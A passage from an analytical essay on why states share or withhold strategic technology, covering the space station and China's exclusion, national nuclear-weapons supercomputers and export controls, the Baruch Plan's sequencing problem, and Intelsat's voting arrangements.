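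Soyuz again became the only way for crews to reach the station after the last shuttle flight in July 2011. This time the gap lasted almost nine years, until SpaceX, an American company, carried two NASA astronauts there in May 2020. NASA paid for its Soyuz seats, at a price that rose to more than $80 million each. When Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, NASA suspended most of its other contacts with the Russian government but exempted the station, and the two countries kept flying together after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

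This dependence came from joining two programmes that each already had what the other lacked. The partners don't seem to have planned it as a guarantee of peace, but it became one of sorts, because each government would have damaged its own station by cutting off the other. It also left the United States paying whatever Russia charged.

### The case against China

China's dealings with the American space industry had gone badly before anyone proposed that China join the station. In 1995 and 1996, two Chinese rockets carrying American-built satellites failed. American companies helped investigate the failures, and a congressional committee concluded that their advice had improved China's rockets and possibly its missiles. Congress responded in 1998 by putting commercial satellites under the same export controls as weapons. In January 2007, China destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile,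 which made cooperation harder to defend in Washington.

China expressed interest in joining the station later that year. The European Space Agency approved the request in 2010, according to *Did Exclusion Ignite China's Drive to Compete in Space Station Technology?* (Hung, 2022). That was not enough, because under the 1998 treaty an outsider can't even use a laboratory on the station unless all the partners agree.

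In 2011 Representative Frank Wolf, who chaired the subcommittee that funded NASA, added a clause to the agency's budget. The clause, known as the Wolf Amendment, bars NASA and the White House science office from spending money on bilateral cooperation with China or Chinese-owned companies. It also bars NASA from paying to host Chinese visitors. It allows exceptions if officials certify that an activity carries no risk of technology transfer (Aerospace Corporation, 2025). NASA can also attend meetings with China when other countries take part.

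Few people have tested the exceptions to the Wolf Amendment. In 2013, NASA barred Chinese scientists from a conference on distant planets, then reversed the decision, blaming the ban on a misunderstanding (Physics Today's *Ban on US–China space-program ties means missed opportunities for NASA*, 2013). Contacts since then have mostly concerned aviation and earth science, although NASA also coordinated a lunar orbiter's observations of a Chinese landing site, according to The Space Review. Payload's *A Debate on the Wolf Amendment* reported that officials were still debating whether to repeal the amendment almost 15 years after it became law.

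The station's technology was no easier to copy in 2011 than in 1993, so separability doesn't explain why Washington accepted Russia and refused China. The decision had more to do with what each country could contribute. Russia brought two decades of experience, a crew capsule and modules that NASA needed, and it had more to teach than to learn. China had flown only two crewed missions when it asked to join, and the partners had almost finished building the station by the time Wolf wrote his amendment. In Grieco's terms, China would have gained much more than the United States from Chinese participation.

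Politics also favored including Russia and excluding China. In 1993 American officials worried about Russian weakness, and the station let them employ Russian engineers and win a promise on missile exports. By 2011 the concern was China's strength, and nobody was considering a comparable bargain. Wolf was also a prominent critic of China's human-rights record, so suspicion of its technology was not the only motive for his amendment.

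### Whether exclusion slowed China

China has its own station, Tiangong, which is about a fifth the size of the international station. China launched two small test stations, in 2011 and 2016, then Tiangong's first module in April 2021, and completed the basic three-module layout in November 2022.

The American think tank CSIS has published the argument that excluding China only encouraged it to speed up. An essay in The Space Review argues that prestige is the main motive of China's space programme and that Beijing sees the amendment as an attempt to deny it status. Hung disagrees that exclusion set off the Chinese programme, because China had been following a three-step plan towards a station since 1992.

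The dates support Hung. China's leaders approved the permanent station in September 2010, seven months before the Wolf Amendment became law, and aimed to finish it around 2020. They finished about two years late, partly because the heavy rocket that would carry the modules failed in 2017. Since the schedule was set before the ban and the programme still ran slightly behind it, there is little sign that the ban sped up the work. American restrictions do not appear to have caused the delay either.

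If China had joined, it might have spent its money on a laboratory attached to the international station, as Japan and Europe did, and postponed building a station of its own. American secrecy may also have made some Chinese components harder to develop, in ways that launch dates don't show.

China, however, had another source of help in Russia. One of Logsdon and Millar's specialists described China's crew capsule, Shenzhou, as clearly an upgrade of the Russian Soyuz, and said the transfer had happened without the United States noticing. When India tried to buy cryogenic technology from Russia, the United States managed to stop Russia from selling it. Withholding technology seems to have worked much better when the United States could influence every likely supplier.

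Excluding China has also reduced safety. In November 2025, suspected debris cracked a window on a Shenzhou capsule docked at Tiangong. Its crew went home in the next crew's capsule, which left three people on the station without a safe way down until China launched a replacement. An American Dragon could not easily have fetched them, because the two spacecraft have different docking mechanisms. The Space Review points out that even working on a technical solution would raise concerns about technology transfer and require talks between the two governments.

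### Bringing the station down

The station is ageing, and it is too heavy to be left to fall by itself. The United States, Japan, Canada and the European partners have committed to operating it until 2030, but Russia committed in 2023 to operating it only until 2028. In June 2024 NASA gave SpaceX a contract worth up to $843 million to build a vehicle that would steer the station into a remote part of the ocean. The descent was planned for early 2031.

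NASA wanted to rent room on private stations after the International Space Station retired, instead of building another station with other governments. American companies, including Axiom Space and Vast, have been developing private stations. Another project, Starlab, has shareholders from Europe, Japan and Canada, so some of the old partnership could continue through companies. Russia has planned its own station.

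If the private stations are late, Tiangong could be the only inhabited station in orbit for a time. Hung expects that American scientists would then need China's permission for experiments, and the Wolf Amendment would make it hard for NASA to ask for it. China has already begun to choose guests, and in February 2025 it agreed to train astronauts from Pakistan. The 1998 treaty doesn't commit its members to a successor, so any government that wants another shared station will have to negotiate it from the beginning.

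## Why weapons supercomputers stayed national

The space station's partners shared the station but kept their rocket designs to themselves. Nuclear-armed states don't share the supercomputers they use to simulate warheads, even though much of the hardware is commercially available and scientists from many countries use similar machines for open research.

### Replacing the test explosion

The United States held its last nuclear test explosion in September 1992, and France and China held theirs in 1996. All three governments still need to know whether their warheads would work. Plutonium and explosives change with age, and a factory may not be able to remake a part exactly. Weapons laboratories once exploded devices to study such changes, and now they mostly calculate the effects.

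*Les 20 ans du programme Simulation* (2016), a brochure from the French atomic energy commission (CEA), describes how a program simulates a warhead through the chemical explosion, nuclear fission and nuclear fusion. Pressures reach several billion times that of the atmosphere, and temperatures can reach a billion degrees. Nobody can exactly solve the equations for the movement of matter, neutrons and radiation, so the program divides the warhead into tens or hundreds of millions of small cells and solves a simpler version of the equations in each, one short time step after another.

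Smaller cells give more accurate results but require much more computation. Halving the width of every cell in all three dimensions produces eight times as many cells. The time step usually has to halve as well, so that a shock wave can't jump across a cell in one step, and the work grows 16-fold. A computer N times as fast can therefore use cells only about N^(1/4) times narrower in the same running time. The French laboratory's computing power grew 20,000-fold between 1996 and 2010, which by this rule allows cells about 12 times narrower.

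In December 1996, ASCI Red, at the American weapons laboratory Sandia, became the first computer to reach one teraflop, or a trillion calculations per second. It cost roughly $50 million. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore, cost the weapons programme about $600 million, 12 times as much, and is about 1.7 million times as fast.

| Weapons computer | Country | Year | Speed (teraflops) |
|---|---|---|---|
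| ASCI Red | United States | 1996 | 1 |
| TERA 1 | France | 2001 | 5 |
| TERA 10 | France | 2005 | 50 |
| Roadrunner | United States | 2008 | 1,000 |
| TERA 100 | France | 2010 | 1,300 |
| El Capitan | United States | 2025 | 1,809,000 |

The computers are only part of the expense. France spent about €7 billion over 20 years on its simulation programme, which also included a large X-ray machine and a laser comparable to the National Ignition Facility. Experiments on these machines check one part of the calculation at a time. According to CEA, only the results of old nuclear tests can check the whole calculation at once.

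The United States carried out more than 1,000 nuclear tests, France about 200 and China about 45. France used its final tests to try out a "robust" type of warhead, which is less sensitive to small changes in manufacturing. A country without records from such tests could buy an identical computer and write its own program, but it would be much less able to judge whether the results were correct.

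It would also lack experienced designers. In the past, a French designer had to predict the results of several real explosions before taking responsibility for a weapon. CEA calls training and certifying new designers the main difficulty for a country that has given up testing.

### The same hardware, open and closed

The computers themselves are much less unusual. TOP500 ranks the world's fastest publicly known computers twice a year. In June 2026, its *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) listed a new machine at the Italian energy company Eni with the same architecture as El Capitan and almost a third of its speed. Frontier and Aurora, the fastest American machines after El Capitan, are at laboratories that do open science, and researchers abroad can apply to use them.

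El Capitan was briefly available for open research. Before Livermore moved it to classified work in 2025, a team that included university scientists used it to develop a tsunami forecasting system. Livermore also has a smaller machine of the same design, Tuolumne, for unclassified research.

France put its open and closed computers in the same complex near Paris. CEA reserved its TERA machines for defence. Researchers from across Europe got 80 per cent of the time on a second computer, Curie, and French laboratories got the other 20 per cent. A third computer served industry. France's weapons physicists also measured the properties of materials at academic facilities, including a synchrotron in Grenoble and an accelerator at Los Alamos in the United States.

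The main secrets are in the computer programs, the test records and the questions that designers ask. The programs contain their authors' best understanding of how a warhead works. Even a list of recent calculations could help an adversary by revealing which component worried the designers.

Sharing a weapons computer would also save little money. Two laboratories that each have enough work to fill a machine need twice the capacity of one, so a joint machine would mostly just save them some overheads. The small savings and the high sensitivity of the work help explain why governments have not pooled these machines.

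Yet governments have put much of their effort into restricting hardware, because it is the part that foreigners can buy. *Cold War Computer Arms Race* describes how American companies such as IBM and Control Data adapted technology from military research for business customers. A foreign laboratory could order one of their machines from a sales office, but it could not buy American test data.

### The computer France could not buy

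France was an American ally, but it wanted nuclear forces outside NATO's control. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 294* (1964) directed American agencies not to help France build them. The ban covered equipment sales, joint research and exchanges of information that would significantly affect the programme's timing, quality or cost. It also covered help that would identify the United States as a major supplier.

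Secretary of State Rusk soon had to apply the directive to two computers. In *Letter From Secretary of State Rusk to the President's Special Assistant*, he supported sending France 63 kilograms of enriched uranium because the United States had promised it in an earlier agreement and the amount would make little difference. He was less sure about the computers. The United States had not promised to sell them, but he wondered whether refusing would slow the French enough to justify interfering in trade.

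Washington refused the export licence in May 1965, according to *Les supercalculateurs* (Mounier-Kuhn, 2013), although other accounts put the refusal a year later. In October 1966 the American and French finance ministers, Henry Fowler and Michel Debré, reached a compromise. CEA's civilian side could buy American machines, and it received a Control Data 6600 in 1967 and a large IBM computer in 1968, but the weapons division remained barred. The compromise depended on French promises because the same computer could model both reactors and bombs.

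The embargo probably did not delay the French hydrogen bomb much. Pierre Billaud, who directed the centre that designed French warheads until 1966, recalled that his team already had powerful American-made computers, including an IBM Stretch. In 1965 one of his department heads wanted to devote all the available computing power to a new program. Billaud thought they were missing a basic idea that better calculations would not provide. A colleague, Michel Carayol, found it in April 1967. Other scientists were slow to accept it, and a tip from a foreign source helped speed up the work. France tested its first hydrogen bomb in August 1968.

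Billaud lost his post because President de Gaulle thought the work was going too slowly. Billaud mostly blamed the French government's late and clumsy support, though he would have had good reason to blame the American embargo if it had been the obstacle.

The refusal helped persuade France to build up its own computer industry. Another reason was that the American company General Electric had taken over Bull, the leading French manufacturer, in 1964. The government launched a national programme, Plan Calcul, in 1966. *Plan Calcul* (2022), a history based on the programme's archives, found that the state had wanted an ordinary commercial industry but ended up as its funder, entrepreneur and customer.

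Plan Calcul did little for the weapons designers, however. Mounier-Kuhn notes that it concentrated on medium-sized business computers and that its plans for a large scientific machine stayed vague. By 1975 the weapons division was trying to buy another American computer, the Control Data 7600.

This time the embargo caused confusion within the American government. Lodal and Sonnenfeldt explained in *Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff* that Henry Kissinger, now secretary of state, had told the French he would view their request sympathetically, and the French had then ordered the machine. IBM objected because officials had consistently told it that such sales were forbidden. Fowler had also argued in 1966 that the treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere could prohibit the exports, but Lodal and Sonnenfeldt saw little basis for this.

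In May 1976, Kissinger recommended an exception in *Memorandum From Secretary of State Kissinger to President Ford*. He expected that refusing the sale would offend France and perhaps slow its weapons programme, but not stop it. He also hoped the sale would encourage France to keep its tests underground and help restrict exports of sensitive nuclear technology. As with Russia's rocket-engine contract in 1993, American officials saw that a commercial sale could help them win a promise on proliferation.

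France's weapons laboratory reduced its dependence on American manufacturers by developing TERA 10 and TERA 100 with Bull, which was French again by then. The laboratory gave sovereignty as one of its reasons, but this was about 40 years after the first refusal under the embargo.

### Speed limits for exports

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted computer exports to the Communist bloc through COCOM. In the late 1960s the Soviet Union decided to copy the architecture of IBM's System/360 computers. This let it use IBM-compatible software but tied much of its industry to American designs. The Soviet Union continued to develop and test warheads, so the embargo probably hurt its civilian economy more than its nuclear arsenal.

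In the 1990s American officials tried to separate dangerous computers from harmless ones by speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). From 1996, an exporter needed a licence to sell Russia or China a computer above 2,000 MTOPS for military use or 7,000 for civilian use. By early 2002 the government had raised the limit to 190,000, because ordinary business computers kept getting faster. Buyers could also connect many small machines to make a large one.

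The limits also depended on knowing who would use the machine. In 1998 IBM's Russian subsidiary pleaded guilty to illegally exporting computers to Arzamas-16, the laboratory that designed the first Soviet atomic bomb, and paid $8.5 million. The sale was illegal because of the buyer, since the hardware was modest enough to sell legally to many other customers.

### The blacklisted Chinese centres

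The United States later relied more on restricting exports to specific customers. In February 2015 the Commerce Department restricted exports to four Chinese institutions, including the supercomputing centre in Guangzhou, because it believed that two of their computers had supported work on nuclear explosives. One was Tianhe-2, then the world's fastest computer, which its operators had been planning to upgrade with new Intel chips.

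After the United States banned the export of chips for Tianhe-2 in 2015, the machine's upgrade had to use Chinese-designed accelerators and came about two years late. Yet in June 2016 China took first place in the TOP500 ranking with another machine, Sunway TaihuLight, which used Chinese processors and was nearly three times as fast as Tianhe-2. As with the Tiangong space station, the national programme was under way before the American restriction, since an earlier Sunway computer had used Chinese processors in 2011.

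In 2019 the US Commerce Department added the manufacturer Sugon and several related organizations to its Entity List, which restricts exports to them. Two years later it added seven more, including the Wuxi centre that houses TaihuLight and the Shanghai centre that designed its processors. In *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2021), the Bureau of Industry and Security accused the seven of obtaining American goods for activities that supported China's military or its programmes for weapons of mass destruction. The notice didn't give the evidence or identify particular computers. Exporters could still apply for a licence, but officials would start from a presumption of refusal.

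Another of the seven was the National Supercomputing Center in Shenzhen, also known as the Shenzhen Cloud Computing Center. In June 2026, five years after the restriction, its LineShine computer became the fastest on the TOP500 list. LineShine uses Chinese processors connected by a Chinese network.

| | LineShine | El Capitan |
|---|---|---|
| Standard speed test (exaflops) | 2.198 | 1.809 |
| Mixed-precision test (exaflops) | 7.92 | 16.7 |
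| Efficiency (billion calculations per second per watt) | 52 | 61 |

LineShine is about a fifth faster than El Capitan on the standard test but less than half as fast on the mixed-precision test, which allows the less exact arithmetic that AI programs often use. TOP500 attributes the slower result to LineShine's lack of specialized accelerators. American restrictions may have encouraged China to leave them out, but a machine meant mainly for scientific simulation might have had a similar design without the restrictions.

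The restrictions therefore disrupted particular machines more than they held back China's programme as a whole. They also gave Chinese chip designers a guaranteed market, since the listed centres could no longer count on foreign suppliers. Without the restrictions, China might have bought more American chips and spent less on its own. But it had wanted independence before 2015, so the bans probably sped up an existing policy. They must also have raised its costs, though outsiders can't easily estimate by how much.

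One effect of the US restrictions was to make China's computers harder to track. China had more than 220 machines in the TOP500 list in 2019, but then stopped submitting its most advanced ones. By November 2025, according to insideHPC's *TOP500* (2025), China was known to have several machines of about an exaflop but no longer took part in the list. Many Western specialists suspected that Chinese operators wanted to avoid more sanctions. If so, the restrictions left the United States with less information about its rival.

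LineShine ended that absence at the top of the list. An operator that already faces American restrictions and no longer needs American processors has less to lose from publicity. But one submission doesn't mean China has disclosed everything. In November 2026 the list included only 18 Chinese machines, compared with 163 American ones, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026).

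The ranking has also become a poorer guide to overall computing power. The top five were the same in November as in June, and only 27 of the 500 systems were new, the fewest in the list's history. In *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown as AI data centers*, Shilov (2026) links the slowdown to AI companies, which are taking much of the new hardware. Those companies don't have to submit their machines either.

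### What close allies will share

Britain and the United States share more about nuclear weapons than any other two countries have openly acknowledged sharing. British scientists had worked on the first American bombs, but Congress ended most of this cooperation in 1946. Britain tested an atomic bomb in 1952 and a thermonuclear device in 1957. The two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement in July 1958, after Congress changed the law to allow cooperation on nuclear weapons with an ally that had already made substantial progress in developing them.

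That condition reduced the risk of sharing. An ally that already had the bomb could learn from the Americans how to make better warheads, but sharing would not create a new nuclear power. Britain also came to rely on American missiles for its submarines, which made it an unlikely rival. In Grieco's terms, the United States had little reason to be sensitive to Britain's gains.

The agreement covers weapon design as well as materials and equipment, and British scientists tested devices in Nevada until 1991. Since testing stopped, each side has had another reason to value the other's expertise, because neither can check its calculations with a test explosion. If two experienced teams calculate the same effect separately and disagree, at least one has made a mistake. In 2024 the governments removed the expiry date from the agreement's provisions on transfers of materials and equipment.

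France did not get the same treatment. When the United States considered selling it a nuclear submarine, Chet Holifield, chairman of the congressional atomic energy committee, opposed sharing secrets with countries "whose political structure is unstable and whose security capability is questionable", TIME reported. He objected partly because even a friendly ally can accidentally leak secrets to an enemy.

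In November 2010, under a treaty called Teutatès, Britain and France agreed to build and share a more limited facility, Epure, at Valduc in Burgundy. Its powerful X-ray machines photograph weapon materials in the instant before a nuclear reaction would begin, so the experiments produce no nuclear explosion. According to CEA, the two countries' technical needs and schedules were so similar that one programme could serve both.

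An X-ray facility is much easier to share than a weapons computer. Each experiment takes a long time to prepare and is over in a fraction of a second, so two laboratories can take turns on one machine. Each country can also run its own experiments without letting the other examine the device, which protects British and French designs and the American information that Britain has promised not to pass on.

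The two agreements involve different kinds of sharing. Britain and the United States can exchange knowledge that took decades to acquire because each trusts the other with its secrets. Britain and France split the cost of a building and share access to it. They had to trust each other enough to depend on the same facility, but they did not have to reveal how their warheads work.

### Europe's pooled civilian computers

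European countries have been much more willing to share civilian supercomputers. They set up the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking in 2018 to buy machines with money from the European Union and participating governments. Its fastest is JUPITER, at Jülich in Germany, which reached exactly one exaflop in November 2025. JUPITER cost about €500 million, including several years of operation. EuroHPC paid half, and the German federal government and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia paid the rest.

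EuroHPC and the host country divide the computing time roughly in proportion to what each has paid, and each chooses the projects for its own share. A climate scientist in Portugal can run a program in Jülich without learning how to build the computer. The work is mainly civilian research, so users can usually publish their results, and governments don't have to reveal anything about their weapons.

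Pooling works here even though computing time is limited, because many researchers need a very large machine only occasionally. A university that wants one exaflop for a week does not need its own supercomputer. Access to the machine also gives smaller countries a reason to pay.

EuroHPC has chosen CEA's computing complex near Paris to host its second exascale machine, Alice Recoque, but France still runs its weapons computers separately. In 2016 CEA hoped to have an exascale weapons computer by about 2020. In June 2026 EuroHPC's JUPITER was still the only European exascale machine on the public list, so Europe's shared civilian programme reached exascale before any European weapons laboratory publicly did.

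States also keep supercomputers national for reasons other than weapons. Japan has no nuclear weapons, but it built Fugaku for its own research institute, RIKEN, and plans a successor for around 2030, according to JST (2025). National ownership can support domestic manufacturers and guarantee local scientists access. Japan still lets foreign researchers use some of Fugaku's time, as the United States does with Frontier.

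JUPITER also depends on a country outside the partnership, because its main processors come from the American company Nvidia. EuroHPC has been funding work on European processors to reduce this dependence.

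## What happened when the leading state offered to share

Nuclear-armed states have kept their weapons computers from their rivals, but in 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority own the mines and factories that supply atomic bombs, including its own. The Soviet Union refused. In 1964 the United States led in satellite technology and offered to share it, mostly with its allies. That offer led to Intelsat, which owned and ran a worldwide system of communications satellites.

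In both cases, American officials expected their lead to shrink. A paper in US State Department records argued for seeking control of atomic weapons early, because American pre-eminence "will wane with the passage of time". Negotiators thought much the same about satellites. Grieco expected a declining state to worry more about its partners' gains, but a state that foresees its own decline also has a reason to settle terms while it can still get good ones.

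### Why inspectors were not enough

In January 1946 a State Department committee under Dean Acheson asked five consultants to work out how the world could control atomic energy. David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power agency, chaired the group. The other members were J. Robert Oppenheimer and three company executives. Their work became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) concluded that a ban on atomic bombs enforced by inspectors would fail. Producing material for power and producing it for bombs involve mostly the same steps, so inspectors at a lawful plant would have to prove that no material was going missing. By one estimate, a single uranium enrichment plant would need 300 inspectors. They would have to question staff of every rank and keep track of scientists, and few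 talented people would want the job. Inspectors who did no research of their own might also fail to recognize a factory that used a new method. Any government that suspected its neighbour of cheating would be tempted to cheat as well.

The consultants proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own every dangerous activity: uranium and thorium mines, refineries, enrichment plants, reactors that made plutonium, and research on explosives. Any such plant under national control would then be illegal, so inspectors would only have to find it, not audit what it produced. The Authority would also do advanced research, which would help it recognize new dangers. States could still get licences to run research reactors, make radioactive isotopes for medicine and science, and generate some nuclear power.

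CERN's founders separated safe from dangerous work by choosing a different field. The consultants tried to separate the two within one industry, and they admitted that the dividing line would move as the science changed. They also misplaced the line, because they expected to make reactor fuel safe by "denaturing" it so that nobody could use it in a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, note that this is not technically possible. Illegal plants might also have been hard to find. General Leslie Groves, who had led the wartime bomb project, told colleagues that August that hiding American enrichment processes inside a large factory would not be difficult.

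International ownership could not stop a country from seizing the plants on its own soil. The consultants therefore wanted to spread plants and stockpiles among countries, so that a seizure would warn the others, who could then take over the plants in their own territory. The warning might be short, since a country that seized a plant could perhaps build a bomb within a year.

### Who would go first

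The consultants wanted the Authority to take over in stages. They gave a rough order, beginning with raw materials, but left most of the timetable to negotiators.

| Stage | What the Soviet Union would give up | What the United States would give up |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiation | Little | Some theoretical information |
| Raw materials | Secrecy about its uranium, then control of its mines | Control of its own mines |
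| Production | The right to build its own plants | Its plants and industrial know-how |
| Explosives | Any remaining weapons research | Its bombs, bomb designs and weapons laboratory |

Under the plan, the United States could keep making bombs at first. Acheson's committee estimated that the earliest disclosures might shorten a well-equipped country's five-year bomb programme by up to a year. If the plan broke down partway, the existing plants would still be on American soil, and the United States would be "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons".

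President Truman gave the negotiations to Bernard Baruch, a financier, who presented an amended version, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June. The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of its existing ones and hand over its know-how, but only after the control system was working and the members had agreed on punishments for violators. Zaidi and Dafoe treat the early survey of Soviet uranium as central to Baruch's tougher plan, but the more generous version had the same imbalance, because the consultants had already called raw materials the Authority's first job.

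Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, compared the offer to a card game. He said the Soviet Union's only two cards were American ignorance of its atomic research and of its uranium, and that the United States was asking to see both before deciding whether to keep playing.

A little algebra shows why the order mattered so much. Suppose a completed agreement is worth G to a state, and a collapse after the state has made its concessions costs it L. If the state thinks the agreement has a probability p of being completed, joining is worth

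pG − (1 − p)L

which is positive when p is greater than L/(G + L). Let G be 10 for both countries. If the Soviet Union opens its territory first, a collapse might cost it 30 and the United States only 5. The Soviet Union should then join only if it thinks success is more than 75 per cent likely, while the United States needs only 33 per cent. If the United States destroys its bombs first, the positions are reversed. Each government could therefore reject the other's timetable even if it sincerely wanted control.

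Smaller, alternating steps would reduce the risk to both sides, but some concessions are hard to divide. For example, if American geologists mapped a Soviet uranium deposit, the Soviet Union could not take that information back.

The Americans had not settled what they were promising. The US State Department's *Notes of a Meeting Between the United States Delegation* (1946) record a discussion between Baruch's team and senior officers that August. Admiral Turner pointed out that the United States had made no definite commitment to destroy its bombs, although the public seemed to believe it had. General Kenney wanted the United States to keep a stockpile in trust for the United Nations. Groves thought the plan's stages would take at least five years, even if they overlapped. Baruch's colleague John Hancock said there was no intention of compromising on the plan's basic principles.

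### The veto and the Soviet reply

The United Nations Charter let the Security Council impose penalties only if none of its five permanent members objected. Baruch wanted an exception, saying, "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements." The consultants had avoided the subject of enforcement so as not to suggest distrust of the Soviet Union, according to the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. Most UN members were closer to Washington than to Moscow, so without a veto the Soviet Union could expect to lose any vote on penalties.

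The veto probably mattered less than either side implied. The only serious penalty for a great power was war, and the United States could threaten that without a vote. The commission's final report suggested that a grave violation might justify self-defence under the UN Charter, according to a newspaper story in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. Baruch's demand therefore added little to American security, and it gave the Soviet delegation a respectable reason to refuse.

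The Soviet counter-proposal reversed the order of the steps. Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, presented his *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (1946) five days after Baruch's speech. Governments would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and would discuss only afterwards how to check compliance. Each country would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would remain. The United States would have lost its bombs without knowing whether the Soviet Union was building any. In July Gromyko added that the Security Council could also impose sanctions, but he said the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection (New Zealand Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*).

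The Soviet Union showed a slight inclination to change its position, though the Department of Energy's historians write that neither side showed any. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes cables from Stalin's files which show that a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation complained in October that the Soviet Union appeared to oppose verification altogether. In November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system. But the Soviet Union would presumably have kept its veto there, and the Wilson Center's account warns against assuming that Stalin thought an agreement possible or even desirable.

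At the end of December the commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. In *Letter Accepting Resignation of Bernard M. Baruch*, Truman congratulated Baruch on a plan "accepted by a vote of ten to nothing". The plan still had to pass the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it, and by early 1947 it was effectively dead.

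### Whether any version could have worked

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the Baruch Plan failed for several independent reasons. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up the programme, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his bombs either. In October 1946 a Soviet diplomat, A. A. Sobolev, privately told one of Baruch's aides that his government wanted to pursue its own policies without outside interference.

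Many American officials were only weakly committed to control. The United States was rapidly demobilizing its army and relied on the bomb to offset Soviet troops in Europe. Some officials also thought the Soviet Union was too backward to catch up soon. Even if both governments had been sincere, any inspection thorough enough to reassure Washington would have exposed Soviet military secrets and weaknesses.

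Zaidi and Dafoe think large changes might have made control possible, including Stalin's death in autumn 1945, military parity between the two countries, and much less conflict over Europe and Asia. Better drafting or a more tactful negotiator would probably not have been enough.

But the Americans never tested this by making a better offer. In December 1945 the State Department had drawn up a plan that allowed one stage to begin before the previous one was complete, but influential senators insisted that each stage be completed first. Washington could also have offered to pause bomb production while geologists surveyed Soviet uranium. The aide who spoke to Sobolev concluded that a pause would not persuade the Soviet Union to accept inspection, and he was probably right about Stalin. But the evidence for Stalin's intentions comes largely from his bomb programme and later recollections, and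 a pause would have tested them while giving up fairly little. The order of the steps made the American plan easy to refuse, even if Stalin would have refused any other plan.

### A satellite system that needed partners

The United States had an even clearer lead in communications satellites. It launched its first in 1958, while France and Germany launched theirs in 1974. In 1962 Congress set up COMSAT, a private company under some government influence, to create a global system with other countries. COMSAT raised $200 million from investors and ordered the first satellite before any foreign government had signed an agreement.

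Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) examines why the United States didn't act alone. President Kennedy wanted a quick success after the Soviet Union put the first man in space in April 1961. He also wanted to reach developing countries before they turned to Communism, and a system that the United States imposed on them would have made poor propaganda.

Another reason was to stop the telephone company AT&T from building its own system. AT&T favoured satellites in medium orbits, which move across the sky and need expensive ground stations to follow them. Its system would mainly have served the profitable route between America and Europe. The government preferred geostationary satellites, which stay above the same point on the equator and can serve simpler stations in poorer countries. The American military liked them too, because they would let it set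 up portable stations wherever it deployed.

The United States also needed other countries' consent, because an international telephone link, unlike an atomic bomb, requires another country's cooperation. Those countries had to build ground stations or let Americans build them, and they voted as equals in the international body that allocated radio frequencies.

Washington negotiated with a small group, mostly of Western countries, and kept the talks out of the United Nations, where it feared Soviet delays and demands for equal votes. The Europeans considered threatening to build a rival system but realized they lacked the technology, so they bargained together for better terms. The United States insisted on including Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight to the Europeans. The governments signed an interim agreement in August 1964, two years after Congress created COMSAT.

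### Control with 60.1 per cent of the votes

Each member's votes matched its share of the investment, which the negotiators based on expected use of the system. They estimated use from telephone traffic. Counting some very long domestic calls, such as those to Hawaii, raised the American share. The United States started with 60.1 per cent.

The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (Her Majesty's Stationery Office, 1966) required only a simple majority for ordinary decisions, so the United States could make them alone. On 14 important subjects, including budgets, large contracts and the type of satellite, it needed another 12.5 per cent of the vote. If the members could not agree within 60 days, the requirement fell to 8.5 per cent for certain decisions about the first satellites.

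| Decision | Votes needed beyond the American 60.1% | Votes that could block the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | None |
| Important | 12.5% | More than 27.4% |
| Some important decisions after 60 days | 8.5% | More than 31.4% |

The other members had 39.9 per cent between them. Canada, Japan and Australia together had 8.5 per cent, which left the Europeans with about 31.4. A united Europe could therefore block important decisions for 60 days, but after that the United States could pass some of them with the support of Canada, Japan and Australia. In practice the members made most decisions unanimously.

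Countries that joined later could bring in quotas totalling no more than 17 per cent, and everyone else's share shrank in proportion. Forethought puts the resulting minimum for the United States at 50.5 per cent. A single 17 per cent cut to its initial 60.1 per cent would leave 49.9 per cent. The difference may arise because countries joined one after another, so later newcomers also diluted the shares of earlier ones.

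Members got a share of the revenue, free access to Intelsat's inventions and technical data, and the right to own their ground stations. Unlike ITER's members, they were not guaranteed manufacturing work. Contracts went to the best bid, and a member's investment counted only when bids were equally good. This helped Intelsat buy satellites quickly and cheaply, though it must also have favoured the more experienced American companies. A member could leave with three months' notice once it had settled its share of existing commitments.

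The Europeans accepted American control partly because the agreement was temporary. It required the United States to call a conference in 1969 to discuss permanent terms. The interim rules stayed in force until the members replaced them, so the United States benefited from delay and tried to prolong them.

The United States gave up its voting majority in Intelsat under the permanent treaty, the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* (1981), which came into force in February 1973. The treaty capped the American vote at 40 per cent, however much the United States used the system, and COMSAT's role as manager ended in 1979. The treaty also made it easier for members to set up regional systems. By then Europeans were developing their own satellites, so insisting on the old terms might have driven them away.

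Intelsat largely achieved what Washington wanted. Its first satellite, Early Bird, could carry 240 telephone calls in 1965, and by 1969 the system covered every inhabited continent, in time to broadcast the moon landing. In a history for its fifteenth anniversary, COMSAT reported that membership had grown from 11 countries to more than 100. Regional satellites and fibre-optic cables later took much of Intelsat's business, and the United States lost much of its political interest in the system when the Cold War ended. The members privatized it in 2001.

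### What Intelsat left out

Armed forces built separate satellite systems for their secret communications, and American export rules limited what Intelsat could learn from military satellites. From 1965 the United States also refused to launch communications satellites outside Intelsat, and Europe had no suitable launcher of its own until 1979. America's partners could therefore learn how the satellites worked without gaining the means to launch a competing system.

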